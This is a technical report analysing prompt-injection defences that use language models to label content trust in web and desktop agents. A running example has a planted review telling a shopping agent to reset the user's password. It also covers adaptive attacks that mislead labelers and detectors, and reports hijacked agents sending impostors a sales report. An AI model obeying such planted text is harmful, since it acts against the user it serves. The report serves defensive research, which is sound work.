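# Adaptive attacks on defences that use language models to assign trust labels

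## Background: prompt injection, trust labels and integrity

A trust label records how far a piece of content may influence an AI agent. Defences that use trust labels rely on ordinary program code to hide untrusted content from the agent, or to block actions that such content could have caused. The content must be labelled first, which is hard on web pages and computer screens, and several recent systems give this job to a language model. Their security then depends on how that model behaves when an adaptive attacker writes text to mislead it. An adaptive attacker designs an attack against one particular defence and revises it after seeing the result of each attempt.

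### Agents and indirect prompt injection

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser or an email client, on a user's behalf. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that drives an agent. A program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If the model requests a tool, the program calls it, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer. Each message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool), but on every round the program flattens the messages into one string before sending them to the model.

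That flattening is the main cause of prompt injection. Older computer systems enforce a separation between instructions and data. Processors can mark regions of memory as non-executable, and databases accept queries in a form that prevents a customer's surname from being run as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, points out that language models have no such built-in separation, because trusted and untrusted text arrive as a single stream of tokens. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, make the same point about natural language, which serves as both data and executable instructions. Developers can put delimiters around the data and train models to respect them, but persistent attackers have kept getting past both measures.

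In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) cites cases in which instructions hidden in Reddit posts and comments led deployed agents to leak users' one-time login codes and credit card numbers. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a crawl of 1.2 billion URLs that found 15,300 injections. That is about one for every 78,000 URLs, but this rate may understate the risk because attackers choose which pages to write on.

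The following sections use an example from *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), a defence for web agents from UC Berkeley. Alice asks her agent to order a new bow tie from shopping.com. The site's pages mix menus, listings and purchase buttons from the site's developers with customer reviews and advertisements from outside companies. Eve has posted a review with instructions for the agent to reset Alice's password. When the agent opens the product page, Eve's review enters the conversation with the rest of the page. The agent is working in Alice's logged-in session, one click away from her account settings.

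Shopping.com is working as intended in this example. Websites have long defended themselves against visitors who post malicious scripts, but those defences look for executable code, and Eve's review contains only English. Villa and Tan set aside the related problem of a fake review that praises a bad bow tie. An agent asked to find the best-reviewed bow tie has to let reviews influence its choice, and Villa and Tan regard fake reviews as a matter for the site's moderators.

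### Integrity labels and how they spread

In computer security, confidentiality concerns who may see a piece of data and integrity concerns who could have tampered with it. Prompt injection is first of all an integrity problem. The simplest integrity scheme has two labels, trusted ($T$) and untrusted ($U$), with the ordering $T \sqsubseteq U$. The ordering means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the other way round. When a program combines two values, the result takes the join of their labels, written $\sqcup$:

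$$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U, \qquad U \sqcup U = U.$$

In other words, one untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user has a file of patient observations, clinical.txt, which she created herself, and a file of medical studies, medical.txt, from an external database. She asks her agent to append the second to the first, save the result as integrated.txt and email it to a doctor. The new file's label is $T \sqcup U = U$, even if nearly all of the text is hers. If medical.txt contains an instruction to send the file to a stranger, integrated.txt will contain that instruction too, so it also needs the label $U$.

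Language models need a cruder form of the same rule. Nobody can reliably trace which sentence of a long conversation caused which part of a model's response, so Costa and colleagues give each response the join of the labels of everything in the model's context. Before a consequential tool call, a program checks that the call and all its arguments carry the label $T$. This works for Alice up to a point. Once Eve's review has entered the conversation, every later tool call the model requests is untrusted, so the program refuses the password reset but also the purchase of the bow tie.

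FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, gets around this by keeping the untrusted text out of the conversation. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, the program stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to other tools. It can also ask a second, "quarantined" language model about the contents. The quarantined model has no tools, and the program stores its answer in another variable. This split between a privileged model that acts and a quarantined model that reads is known as the dual-LLM pattern. The programmer Simon Willison proposed it in 2023, and most of the systems discussed here use some version of it.

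### Biba's rules

The thinking behind these designs is almost fifty years old. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, working on secure computers for the US Air Force, set out several integrity policies in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His notion of integrity was modest. A subsystem has it if one can trust the subsystem to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, and whether the code is a good one is a separate matter. The policy that people now mean by "the Biba model" is the one he called strict integrity, and it consists of two rules:

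- No read down: a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself.
- No write up: a program may not modify data more trustworthy than itself.

In the University of Texas lecture notes *Modeling Integrity*, Young writes $i(s)$ for the integrity level of a program $s$ and $i(o)$ for that of a piece of data $o$. Higher levels are more trustworthy, so the order is the reverse of the $T \sqsubseteq U$ convention above. A program may read data only if $i(s) \le i(o)$, which stops untrusted data from influencing a trusted program. It may write data only if $i(o) \le i(s)$, which stops an untrusted program from altering trusted data. An ordinary agent breaks the read rule every time it opens a page with comments, and Seip and colleagues identify this rule as the property that indirect prompt injection violates.

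Agent designers have rediscovered the main defect of another of Biba's policies, the low-water mark. Under this policy, a program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and from then on it may modify only data at or below that level. MITRE's report calls this behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program can lose access to objects it needs by reading less trustworthy data, and only a restart restores that access. Alice's agent has the same problem when reading the reviews leaves it unable to buy a bow tie. Hiding untrusted text in variables moves the design from the low-water mark back towards no read down.

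### Labels by fixed rule

All of this assumes that the initial labels are correct. That can be a fair assumption when an agent uses structured tools. An email tool returns the sender, subject and body as separate fields, and mail servers can authenticate the sender's address. Costa and colleagues wrap each tool in a small function that labels its results, field by field if necessary. The f-secure system of Wu and colleagues loads a table of sources when the user logs in. A user may, for instance, mark messages from coworkers as trusted, while unknown external sources stay untrusted.

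CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) belongs to the same family. A privileged model first plans the task. As the plan runs, the system tracks where each value came from and blocks consequential actions that would use untrusted data. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the labels, which CaMeL's designers call "capabilities", are attached to the tools and agents involved. The survey describes trust labelling in general as annotation by a human or by a proxy that a human has configured.

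*PerMIT* (2026), a defence for agents' long-term memory, shows most clearly why this is the easy case. Its first assumption is that the label of a block of data depends only on the source, never on the content, so "the attacker cannot change any label." If the rule makes email bodies untrusted, the body of Eve's email is untrusted whatever she writes in it.

Enforcement works very well with labels of this kind. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. A basic agent without policy checks let 152 injections through, by their own count after they checked the benchmark's verdicts by hand. With policy checks on, none got through. But they had labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. This result is therefore good evidence of what program code can do with correct labels,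 but it doesn't show how to get correct labels when the attacks are unknown. They state that they assume labels are available.

### Pages and screens

A browser has the address a page came from but little other information about who wrote its contents. SOPGuard, the system in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), uses a fixed rule to label data from a page by its origin, which is the scheme, host and port in its URL. Eve cannot alter that label, but her review gets the same one as the purchase button because both come from shopping.com.

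In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that if an agent trusts a whole origin, a crafted review can trigger a purchase, and if it distrusts the whole origin, the user has to approve every consequential action. They built 28 interlinked test websites and ran 56 attacks with five different models, assuming the worst case, in which the attacker dictates a model's output whenever untrusted text has reached it. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard. This is a hard test for a system designed to control flows between origins, since many harmful actions never leave the site they start on, but it is relevant here because Eve's attack also stays on one site.

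Trust labels are harder to apply to screenshots. Some agents view the screen as a picture and move a mouse, and Seip and colleagues note that a picture has "no typed values to carry labels". A button that belongs to the application and one that an attacker has drawn are both just pixels.

Actions have the same ambiguity as content. A policy for an email tool can specify who may receive the email, but a browser agent's click tool can do many different things. Villa and Tan observe that on shopping.com the same click command might complete Alice's purchase, reply to Eve's review or open a sponsored advertisement. On another page it resets a password. The effect of a click depends on the element under it, so a defence has to read the page's structure to tell whether the click is dangerous, and the attacker's content is mixed into that structure. Villa and Tan call this the web entanglement problem.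 They think it prevents CaMeL's approach from carrying over to browser agents, because nobody can judge whether a list of clicks drawn up in advance is safe without seeing the pages.

So the labels need a more fine-grained source than the page's address. Zverev and colleagues propose that the site's operator add integrity attributes to the elements of each page, arguing that only the operator knows which parts customers can write. *Secure-CUA* (2026) uses rules that pair a selector (a pattern that matches certain page elements, such as all comment bodies) with a trust label. Both approaches have the advantage of keeping the attacker's wording out of the decision, but someone has to write the annotations or rules for every site, and most sites today have neither. Prismata needs no help from site developers because a language model infers the labels as the agent browses. Seip and colleagues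 also use language models, to draft labelling rules for each kind of page ahead of time. In this report, a trust-derivation pipeline is a defence that uses language models in either of these ways, and the labeler is the model that assigns the labels.

A labeler can make two kinds of error, with very unequal consequences. If it marks the site's own "Add to cart" button as untrusted, the agent may fail at its task. If it marks Eve's review as trusted, an error called an over-permissive label, her text reaches the model that can take actions and the guarantee no longer holds.

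### The trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts whose failure breaks its security guarantee. "Trusted" here means that everyone depends on these parts, whether or not they are reliable. For agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the security policy and the reference monitor (the component that permits or rejects each action) in this set. If a system uses integrity labels, the labels and the code that spreads and enforces them also belong in the set. The model that drives the agent is outside it, so the guarantee should hold even if an attacker fools the model completely.

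Under the definition in MITRE's report, a reference monitor must check every access, be protected from unauthorised tampering, and be provably correct. A short program that compares labels before forwarding a click has a decent chance of meeting that standard. A language model that produces the labels is also part of the trusted computing base, but it is hard to see how anyone would prove its behaviour correct. Worse, the model takes as input a page that Eve can write on, so its labels depend on the bytes, which the easy case assumed never happens.

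Costa and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem. They mention that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after running it through an injection classifier, and they warn against diluting the guarantees by relying on probabilistic detectors and language models' decisions. In their threat model, Villa and Tan let attackers work on Prismata's trust derivation over many rounds. They do not assume that the labeling models are adversarially robust, which would mean giving the right answer on every input an attacker can construct. If an attacker can make the labeler err by finding the right words, the design has to get its security from controlling which words the labeler sees.

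## How a pipeline derives trust with a language model

A trust-derivation pipeline has five stages. It captures the page or screen, selects the part of the capture that the labeller will read, and has the labeller assign trust labels. It then combines the labels into a permission for each element and enforces the permissions by hiding content or blocking actions. A language model makes the decisions in the labelling stage, and ordinary code handles the other four.

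Prismata works this way, and so do two other systems from 2026. Seip and colleagues built SA-CUA, an agent that operates a whole desktop from screenshots. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes UCM, which masks the untrusted parts of a web page before the agent receives it. Most of the UCM experiments rely on site owners to label their own pages, but the table below covers a version tested with labels inferred by a language model. The accessibility tree in the table is the text outline of a screen that software provides for screen readers.

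| Stage | Prismata | UCM with inferred labels | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Code: page structure and accessibility tree | Code: page structure | Code: screenshot and accessibility tree |
| Select the labeler's input | Code: one element and the elements that enclose it | Code: page structure without the text | Code: accessibility tree without the text |
| Assign labels | Model: judges each element | Model: writes rules that pick out untrusted regions | Model: writes rules that pick out trusted regions |
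| Combine | Code: takes the lower of two permissions | Code: applies all the rules to the page | Code: finds the stored rules for this kind of page |
| Enforce | Code: removes content, rejects actions | Code: masks untrusted regions | Code: masks everything else, blocks clicks and typing there |

In UCM and SA-CUA, the model writes rules, such as one that matches every element with the class name "post-content". SA-CUA stores its rules by page template, so rules written for one forum post also apply to posts the model has never processed. Prismata's models label elements directly, and caching prevents them from labelling the same structure twice.

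The two rule-writing systems also differ in how they handle content that no rule matches. UCM shows it, so a missing rule leaves an attacker's text in view. Because SA-CUA hides it, the agent loses access to a menu or a button when a rule is missing.

### Prismata's three decisions

A browser holds a page as a tree of nested elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. On a simplified product page from shopping.com, the account settings button is inside an account menu, which is inside the page's header. Eve's review is inside a review card, which is inside a section that the site's developer has marked "Customer Reviews". An element's critical path is the chain of elements from the root of the tree down to that element.

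Prismata runs on BrowserGym, a research environment that gives every page element an identifier and limits the agent to a fixed list of actions. To click an element, the agent has to name its identifier. After each action, Prismata captures the page again and uses a language model for each of three kinds of decision about it.

The action gate limits what the agent may do. Prismata lists every element that the agent could click or fill in, and sends a model each element's critical path and the user's task, but nothing else from the page. The model classifies each element as inside or outside the scope of the task. Such limits are worthwhile because, by Microsoft's rule of thumb, an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything that it could do in response to a user's prompt. Alice's agent doesn't need her account settings to buy a bow tie, so the gate blocks access to them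 in advance.

Biba parsing identifies whose content is on the page. Villa and Tan distinguish four origins: the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external sources such as advertisers. The parser works down each path one layer at a time. At each layer, the model receives the element and its ancestors, but not its children or siblings. Code locks the label before revealing the next layer, and no element can have a higher label than its parent. If a layer indicates untrusted content, for instance through the class name "review-card", everything below it inherits the untrusted label and the model receives none of it.

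This applies Biba's two rules to the labeler. When judging a layer, the model does not read the less trustworthy layers below it, and nothing in those lower layers can change a label further up. Villa and Tan accept that this makes some labels less accurate, since a model that could also read an element's children could better identify the element's purpose.

Finally, a policy model receives the task but no page content, and decides which origins the task requires. Cancelling a subscription, for example, should not require content from users, hosted parties or advertisers, so Prismata can remove all three kinds.

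What remains is code. Each element $e$ ends up with a capability, which is the most that the agent may do with it. From lowest to highest, the agent may not see the element, may only read it, or may also interact with it. The action gate and Biba parsing each propose a capability, and Prismata takes the lower one:

$$\text{cap}(e, \text{task}) = \min\big(\text{cap}_{\text{gate}}(e, \text{task}),\ \text{cap}_{\text{biba}}(e, \text{task})\big).$$

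Code deletes the elements marked for removal from the accessibility tree, removes or disables the identifiers of read-only elements, and passes the resulting tree to the agent. When the agent requests an action, code looks up the target's capability again and rejects the request if the capability is too low. This check covers only actions that name an element, which excludes navigation commands such as "go back", but any page those commands lead to goes through the whole process before the agent can act on it.

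### Eve's review and the account settings button

Alice has asked for a new bow tie, and her agent opens the product page. The capture contains both Eve's review and the account settings button.

For the button, the action gate receives the header, the account menu, the button's text and Alice's task. Eve's review is in another branch of the tree, so it does not affect the model's input. The model classifies the button as out of scope. Biba parsing would allow a click because it labels every layer of the button's path as developer content. The pipeline takes the lower of the two permissions, which is read-only, so the agent can see the button but cannot press it.

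Eve's review is plain text with nothing to click, so the action gate does not apply to it. Biba parsing labels the "Customer Reviews" section as user content and stops there, without passing Eve's words to the model. The policy model decides that ordering a bow tie does not require user content. Code then removes the review, so the agent never reads it.

Suppose instead that Alice had asked for the best-reviewed bow tie. The reviews would stay on the page as read-only text. The agent would read Eve's instruction to reset the password and might well try to follow it, but code would reject the click on account settings. If the agent reached the settings page another way, the gate would apply the same check to the reset button. Eve could still influence which bow tie the agent buys.

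Taking the minimum gives Prismata some protection against its own models' errors. A clickable element becomes over-permissive only if the action gate and Biba parsing both err in Eve's favour. But an error in the other direction by either one can remove a button that the task needs. Plain text has less protection than buttons because the action gate does not check it. If the parser labels Eve's review as developer content, the agent will read it, and the gate can only limit what the agent does next.

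Prismata can restrict little in some tasks. For example, an agent that answers customer reviews has to read them and use the reply buttons among them. Villa and Tan acknowledge that some tasks need every kind of content with full capabilities, and suggest that future systems hand these tasks to a quarantined agent.

### Detectors, action guards and provenance rules

People often confuse labelers with detectors, which classify a piece of text as an attack or not. If another customer writes, "Lovely silk, arrived on Tuesday," a detector should let the text through as harmless, but a labeler should still mark it as untrusted because a customer wrote it.

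Seip and colleagues use a broad definition of user-generated content. They count a region as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can cause it to display different content. A post's timestamp is therefore user-generated, because the user chose when to post, but the word "created" in front of it is not. They accept this label for timestamps, even though nobody could fit an instruction into one, because people and models can apply the definition consistently. Judging how much an attacker could express in each field is much harder.

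Eve also has to attack detectors and labelers differently. Against a detector, she can reword her review until it looks innocent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes attackers who rephrase their instructions, split them across several fields or surround them with harmless text, while maintainers have to keep deciding how aggressively to filter. Rewording doesn't change the fact that a customer wrote the review, so it helps Eve against a labeler only if the labeler's input includes her words and they affect its answer.

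An action guard judges what the agent is about to do. Seip and colleagues cite the example of Task Shield, which checks whether each proposed action contributes to the user's stated task. According to Nikolić and colleagues, Google's design for agents in Chrome also includes a model that vets each action and has no access to web content. The design separately limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, so it combines a guard with rules about origins.

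Prismata's action gate resembles a guard in that both compare something with the user's task. The main difference is that a guard checks an action after the agent proposes it, when an injection may already have shaped both the proposal and the agent's stated reasons for it. The gate rules on every clickable element before the agent reads the page, and its input contains nothing the agent wrote.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* objects that when one language model guards another, the injection that takes over the agent may also take over the guard. The objection applies equally to a labeler whose input includes the attacker's text. The survey mentions tight limits on the judge's input and the scope of its decisions as one remedy, but expresses doubt that such a judge could handle open-ended questions. Prismata depends on making the question small enough.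 Its gate has to decide whether one button is relevant to one task, and a short chain of page elements is often enough for that.

Fixed provenance rules need no model, because they take the label from a record of where the content came from. According to the documentation for GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents on software repositories, content from a repository's owners, members and collaborators normally has the level "approved", while a comment from a stranger has the level "none". Code looks up the author's role and removes anything below the workflow's minimum level before the agent can read it. The code therefore removes a stranger's helpful bug report along with malicious ones, unless a maintainer has approved it. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments count as approved.

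A provenance rule can only be as reliable as its record of where content came from. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a defence for agents built into browsers, labels each tool when it is registered, so the label cannot account for malicious content that a legitimate tool returns later. In tests of injections in returned content, 42 of 80 attacks succeeded with no defence and 38 of 80 with the labels alone. FIDES avoids this problem by labelling each result as it arrives. But on shopping.com, the browser has no record of who wrote which element, so a labeler has to infer it.

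### Why designers accept a model

People could annotate the pages instead, and work by Nikolić and colleagues suggests this would take fairly little effort. They needed only 15 to 30 selectors per site to cover all the untrusted regions of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, and they cite an estimate that 3,000 domains account for half of all internet traffic. At that rate, 45,000 to 90,000 selectors would cover those domains. A browser company could probably manage this, although somebody would have to check the selectors whenever a site changed its layout. The other half of the traffic would still have no labels. Finer annotation takes much longer. When Villa and Tan had an expert label individual page captures by hand, each one took about an hour.

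Nikolić and colleagues think that many site owners will eventually label their own pages. They point out that OpenAI already asks owners to add accessibility tags so that its ChatGPT Atlas browser can use their sites more reliably, and trust labels would be a small addition. But an owner can only annotate what is the same for every visitor. The owner of shopping.com can mark a button as leading to the account settings, but cannot know in advance whether Alice's task requires it. Someone or something still has to interpret the task, and in Prismata the action gate and the policy model do this.

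Another option is to ask the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that 15 of 21 production systems ask users to approve individual operations while the agent works. A single coding task can trigger dozens of these prompts, and people then tend to approve them without reading. A defence that asked Alice about every button would soon have the same problem.

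A labeler replaces this human effort with computation. In matched runs of 20 tasks on WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of common kinds of website, Villa and Tan estimate that Prismata raised the cost of model calls from \$1.105 to \$1.623, about 47%. The increase would have been \$2.92 larger without caching. The extra cost is small compared with that of an hour of an expert's time for every page, and this difference explains the approach's appeal better than any claim that models label pages perfectly.

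### Trust labels in products

Up to April 2026, trust labelling seemed to be confined to academic research. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* covered 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins. It found trust labelling in eight of the papers, including FIDES, CaMeL and f-secure, but in none of the production systems or plugins.

That zero depends partly on how the survey defined the category. It counted only labels that were set by people or their proxies and visible to users. It excluded Salesforce's agent platform, which already attached labels to data internally, because users never see them. The survey also had to rely on public documentation, and companies do not always publish how their defences work.

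The finding no longer holds even on the survey's own terms. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that it had added FIDES to Agent Framework, an agent-building toolkit that the survey had examined a few weeks earlier. Microsoft marks the feature as experimental, and developers have to turn it on and label each data source themselves. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's output as trusted, so human labelling can also be too permissive. Microsoft has asked developers whether they would prefer a stricter default.

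When a workflow on a public repository sets no minimum level, GitHub automatically applies "approved". It applies no automatic minimum to private or internal repositories.

Neither product uses a language model to assign trust labels. Both handle data that arrives with a record of its source, such as the author of an issue or the tool that returned a result, and code can turn that record into a label. Language models still appear to assign labels only in research systems such as Prismata, UCM and SA-CUA, so the evidence about how well those labels withstand attackers comes from experiments rather than from real-world use.

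## Why an accurate labeler is not a robust one

A test on ordinary pages measures a labeler's accuracy, which is a different property from robustness. Let $x$ be a piece of a page as the labeler receives it, $y$ its correct label, and $D$ the distribution of pages that the agent visits. The accuracy of a labeler $f$ is its share of correct labels:

$$\text{Acc}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x) = y\big].$$

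For robustness, let $A(x)$ be the set of all versions of $x$ that an attacker could produce by writing in the places open to her, including $x$ itself. The correct label is the same for every version, because a customer's review is still a customer's review whatever it contains. Robust accuracy counts $x$ as a success only if the labeler is right on all of them:

$$\text{RobAcc}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in A(x)\big].$$

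Robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy, but it can be far lower. The definitions are adapted from *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021), which covers classifiers and limits $A(x)$ to inputs within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Eve has more freedom because she can replace her whole review.

A toy example shows how far apart a labeler's accuracy and robust accuracy can be. Suppose shopping.com has 10,000 blocks of text, half written by the site's developers and half by customers as reviews. The labeler marks a block as trusted if it contains the words "our store" and as untrusted otherwise. If 99% of the developers' blocks and 1% of the reviews contain those words, the labeler gets 4,950 blocks right in each half, so its accuracy is 99%. But any customer can make the labeler mark a review as trusted by typing "our store" in it, so its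 robust accuracy on reviews is zero. Its robust accuracy over all 10,000 blocks is 49.5%, because it still labels 4,950 of the developers' blocks correctly and Eve cannot edit those.

A language model doesn't depend on a single phrase, so it is harder to find words that mislead it. But if such words exist for a given review, the labeler is not robust on that review, even if real customers would rarely write them.

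Robustness alone is easy to get. A labeler that marks everything as untrusted never grants Eve's text any trust, but it leaves Alice's agent with a blank page. Villa and Tan, who designed Prismata with Alp Eren Ozdarendeli and Raluca Ada Popa, think no filter can be provably secure "without censoring all content", because any text might act as an instruction to a language model.

### Prismata's validation study

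Villa and Tan tested how accurately language models assign labels in Biba parsing. They randomly chose four page captures from each of five WebArena sites: a copy of GitLab, a map, a Reddit-style forum, a shop and the shop's administration pages. One web security expert labelled all 20 captures by hand, and six language models labelled the same captures. They kept the rest of Prismata fixed, so any difference in what reached the agent came from the labels.

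Let $A_{\text{human}}$ be the set of elements that Prismata admits under the expert's labels and $A_{\text{model}}$ the set it admits under a model's labels. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A_{\text{model}} \cap A_{\text{human}}|}{|A_{\text{model}}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A_{\text{model}} \cap A_{\text{human}}|}{|A_{\text{human}}|}.$$

A labeler with low precision assigns over-permissive labels, while low recall only makes the agent less useful. All six models had a precision above 93%. GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, had the highest precision (98.69%) and the lowest recall (82.69%). Gemini 3 Flash had the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at 95.14%.

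Suppose GPT-5.4-nano's labels admit 200 elements on some page. At its average precision, the expert would have excluded about 2.6 of them. At its average recall, the labels also hide about 41 elements that the expert would have kept. An average is a reasonable way to judge the hidden elements, since most tasks can be completed without a few buttons, but a poor way to judge the wrongly admitted ones, because Eve does not pick elements at random. She can open the shop herself, look for a field that the labels wrongly admit and write there. Some of these elements, such as a date or a star rating, will be of no use to her, but she needs only one useful element.

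Precision also doesn't measure the share of untrusted elements that get through, which is what an attacker would most like to know. On that page, 2.6 leaks would be 26% of the untrusted elements if the expert would have excluded ten, but less than 1% if the expert would have excluded 300. Twenty pages are also too few to find rare errors. If a labeler failed on one page in a hundred, a random sample of 20 would miss the failure 82% of the time.

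All 20 captures were benign. Villa and Tan justify this by arguing that attackers inject text into fields meant for users or outside parties, so labelling those fields accurately helps Prismata restrict them. That is a good argument if the labeler chooses a field's label before it receives the contents. If the contents are part of the input, Eve's review may cause the labeler to mislabel a field that it would label correctly with an ordinary review in it.

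The Prismata paper acknowledges that an F1 of 95% "still leaves room for a single mislabel on a critical element", although Prismata's limits on actions may still contain the attack. It also notes that its expert may have tired and made mistakes. It uses the expert's labels as a reference for comparing models and does not claim they are the ground truth.

### The central argument

The argument against relying on a labeler's accuracy has four premises:

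1. The security guarantee depends on the labels.
2. The labeler reads text that the attacker can write.
3. No known method makes a language model correct on all such text.
4. The attacker chooses the text.

If all four hold, an attacker can search for wording that produces an over-permissive label, and measurements on ordinary pages can't be used to bound her chance of finding it. She may still fail against a particular labeler, but we can't infer that from a precision of 98.69%.

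The defence clearly depends on its labels, because the enforcement code acts on whatever label it receives. But a wrong label doesn't always lead to harm. In Prismata, a button becomes over-permissive only after two wrong decisions, and an agent sometimes ignores planted instructions that it has read. Villa and Tan therefore report how often Prismata neutralised an attack separately from how often attacks succeeded. If an attack fails only because the agent ignored the instructions, the labels contributed nothing, and the user still depends on the model to resist.

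Whether the labeler reads the attacker's text depends on the design, and Prismata's security argument rests mostly on trying to prevent it. The action gate never receives an injection that lies off the critical path, and Biba parsing stops at a structural cue, such as a "review-card" class name, before it reaches an injection further down. The exception is an injection on the critical path with no cue before it, which the labeler may read while making the decision the defence depends on.

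In Villa and Tan's sample of real pages, this unprotected case made up about 0.1% of the paths with untrusted content. But that estimate counts only paths that lead to something the agent can click or fill in. The action gate does not protect plain-text reviews, so their labels depend entirely on whether a cue comes first and the model recognises it.

Seip and colleagues go further and replace every piece of text with its length before a model writes labelling rules. A model then checks some of the proposed rules against the full text, but this check can only delete rules that grant trust. An attacker who fools it can prevent a deletion but cannot add a rule.

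The premise that no known method makes a labeler robust is based on past results, and nobody has proved it. Those results begin with adversarial examples, inputs close to natural ones that a model misclassifies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten proposed detectors and found that many failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models, where stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its own rules). Someone may yet find a method that works, but for now a designer who assumes a robust labeler is relying on something nobody knows how to build.

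Eve chooses her text within limits. A site may restrict the length of reviews or employ moderators, and she may not know what Alice has asked for. Seip and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see the user's prompt, while Villa and Tan allow for attackers who work out the task, for instance by tracking the user across the web. Such limits can make Eve's search slower or harder, but they don't make her reviews resemble the average customer's, which are what an accuracy test samples.

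### Could a better labeler be good enough?

The best reason to doubt the argument is that frontier models have become much harder to hijack. Seip and colleagues chose ten injection tasks they considered hard and ran them through Anthropic's computer-use service with its default safety classifiers on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten injections and completed all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both phishing emails from lookalike senders, and each time sent the impostor a sales report.

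Smaller models did far worse without protection. In two larger suites, where the injection was mixed into the content the task required, attacks hijacked a Qwen3.8-27B agent in 46.2% and 43.6% of tasks, counting a task as hijacked if the attack succeeded in any of three runs. With one run per task, attacks hijacked a GPT-5.6-Luna agent in 38.5% of tasks in each suite.

Anthropic's own figures for Opus 5 are also good. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card lists robustness to prompt injection as the model's largest gain in agentic safety.

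These results are strong evidence of progress, but weaker evidence that a labeler could be safe against an adaptive attacker. If each of ten independent attacks had a 25% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 6% of the time. Seip and colleagues also fixed their injections in advance and did not revise them after Opus 5 resisted. Revision and repetition can matter a great deal. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, in a graphical interface without safeguards had a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

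These numbers are also hard to apply to labelers because they mostly measure whether an agent obeys planted text, and a labeler can fail without obeying anything. If Eve makes her review look like a shipping notice from the shop and the labeler takes it for one, the labeler is wrong about who wrote the text but hasn't followed any instruction. Both of Sonnet 5's failures involved this kind of mistake, because it took an impostor for a colleague. Training a model to ignore instructions on web pages may do little to prevent such mistakes.

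Designers also tend to choose cheap labelers. Villa and Tan considered only models whose running cost was lower than or comparable to that of the web agent, which itself ran on the fairly small GPT-5.4-mini. This makes sense for a defence that calls a model for every new piece of page structure, but it probably makes the defence less robust. Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment, and the attack success rate was 12.0% for the small Haiku 4.5 and 8.0% for the larger Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards reduced the rates to 2.4% and 1.4%. In that test the safeguards mattered more than the size of the model, but neither brought the rate to zero. An expensive labeler would be more practical for SA-CUA, because it reuses its rules.

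#### Adversarial training

A developer could use adversarial training, which means attacking the labeler during training and teaching it the right answer each time. Tramèr considered this the only empirical defence against adversarial examples that had held up over time. But in his figures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best classifier trained without extra data was right on only about 79% of images when an attacker could change each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is in generalising to new ones.

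A labeler trained on known attacks would have to generalise to new ones too, and Eve can do much more than adjust pixels slightly. Villa and Tan suggest fine-tuning Prismata's models with reinforcement learning, though they considered ordinary commercial models good enough for their experiments. Seip and colleagues regard both safety training and classifiers as heuristics that make attacks succeed less often but cannot guarantee protection.

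#### Separate models and votes

Using a separate model for labelling limits the damage Eve can do. Prismata's labelers choose from a fixed set of answers, so she cannot get one to write a persuasive message to the agent or request a tool call. But she only needs a wrong label, and a labeler is no better at handling her text just because it is separate from the agent.

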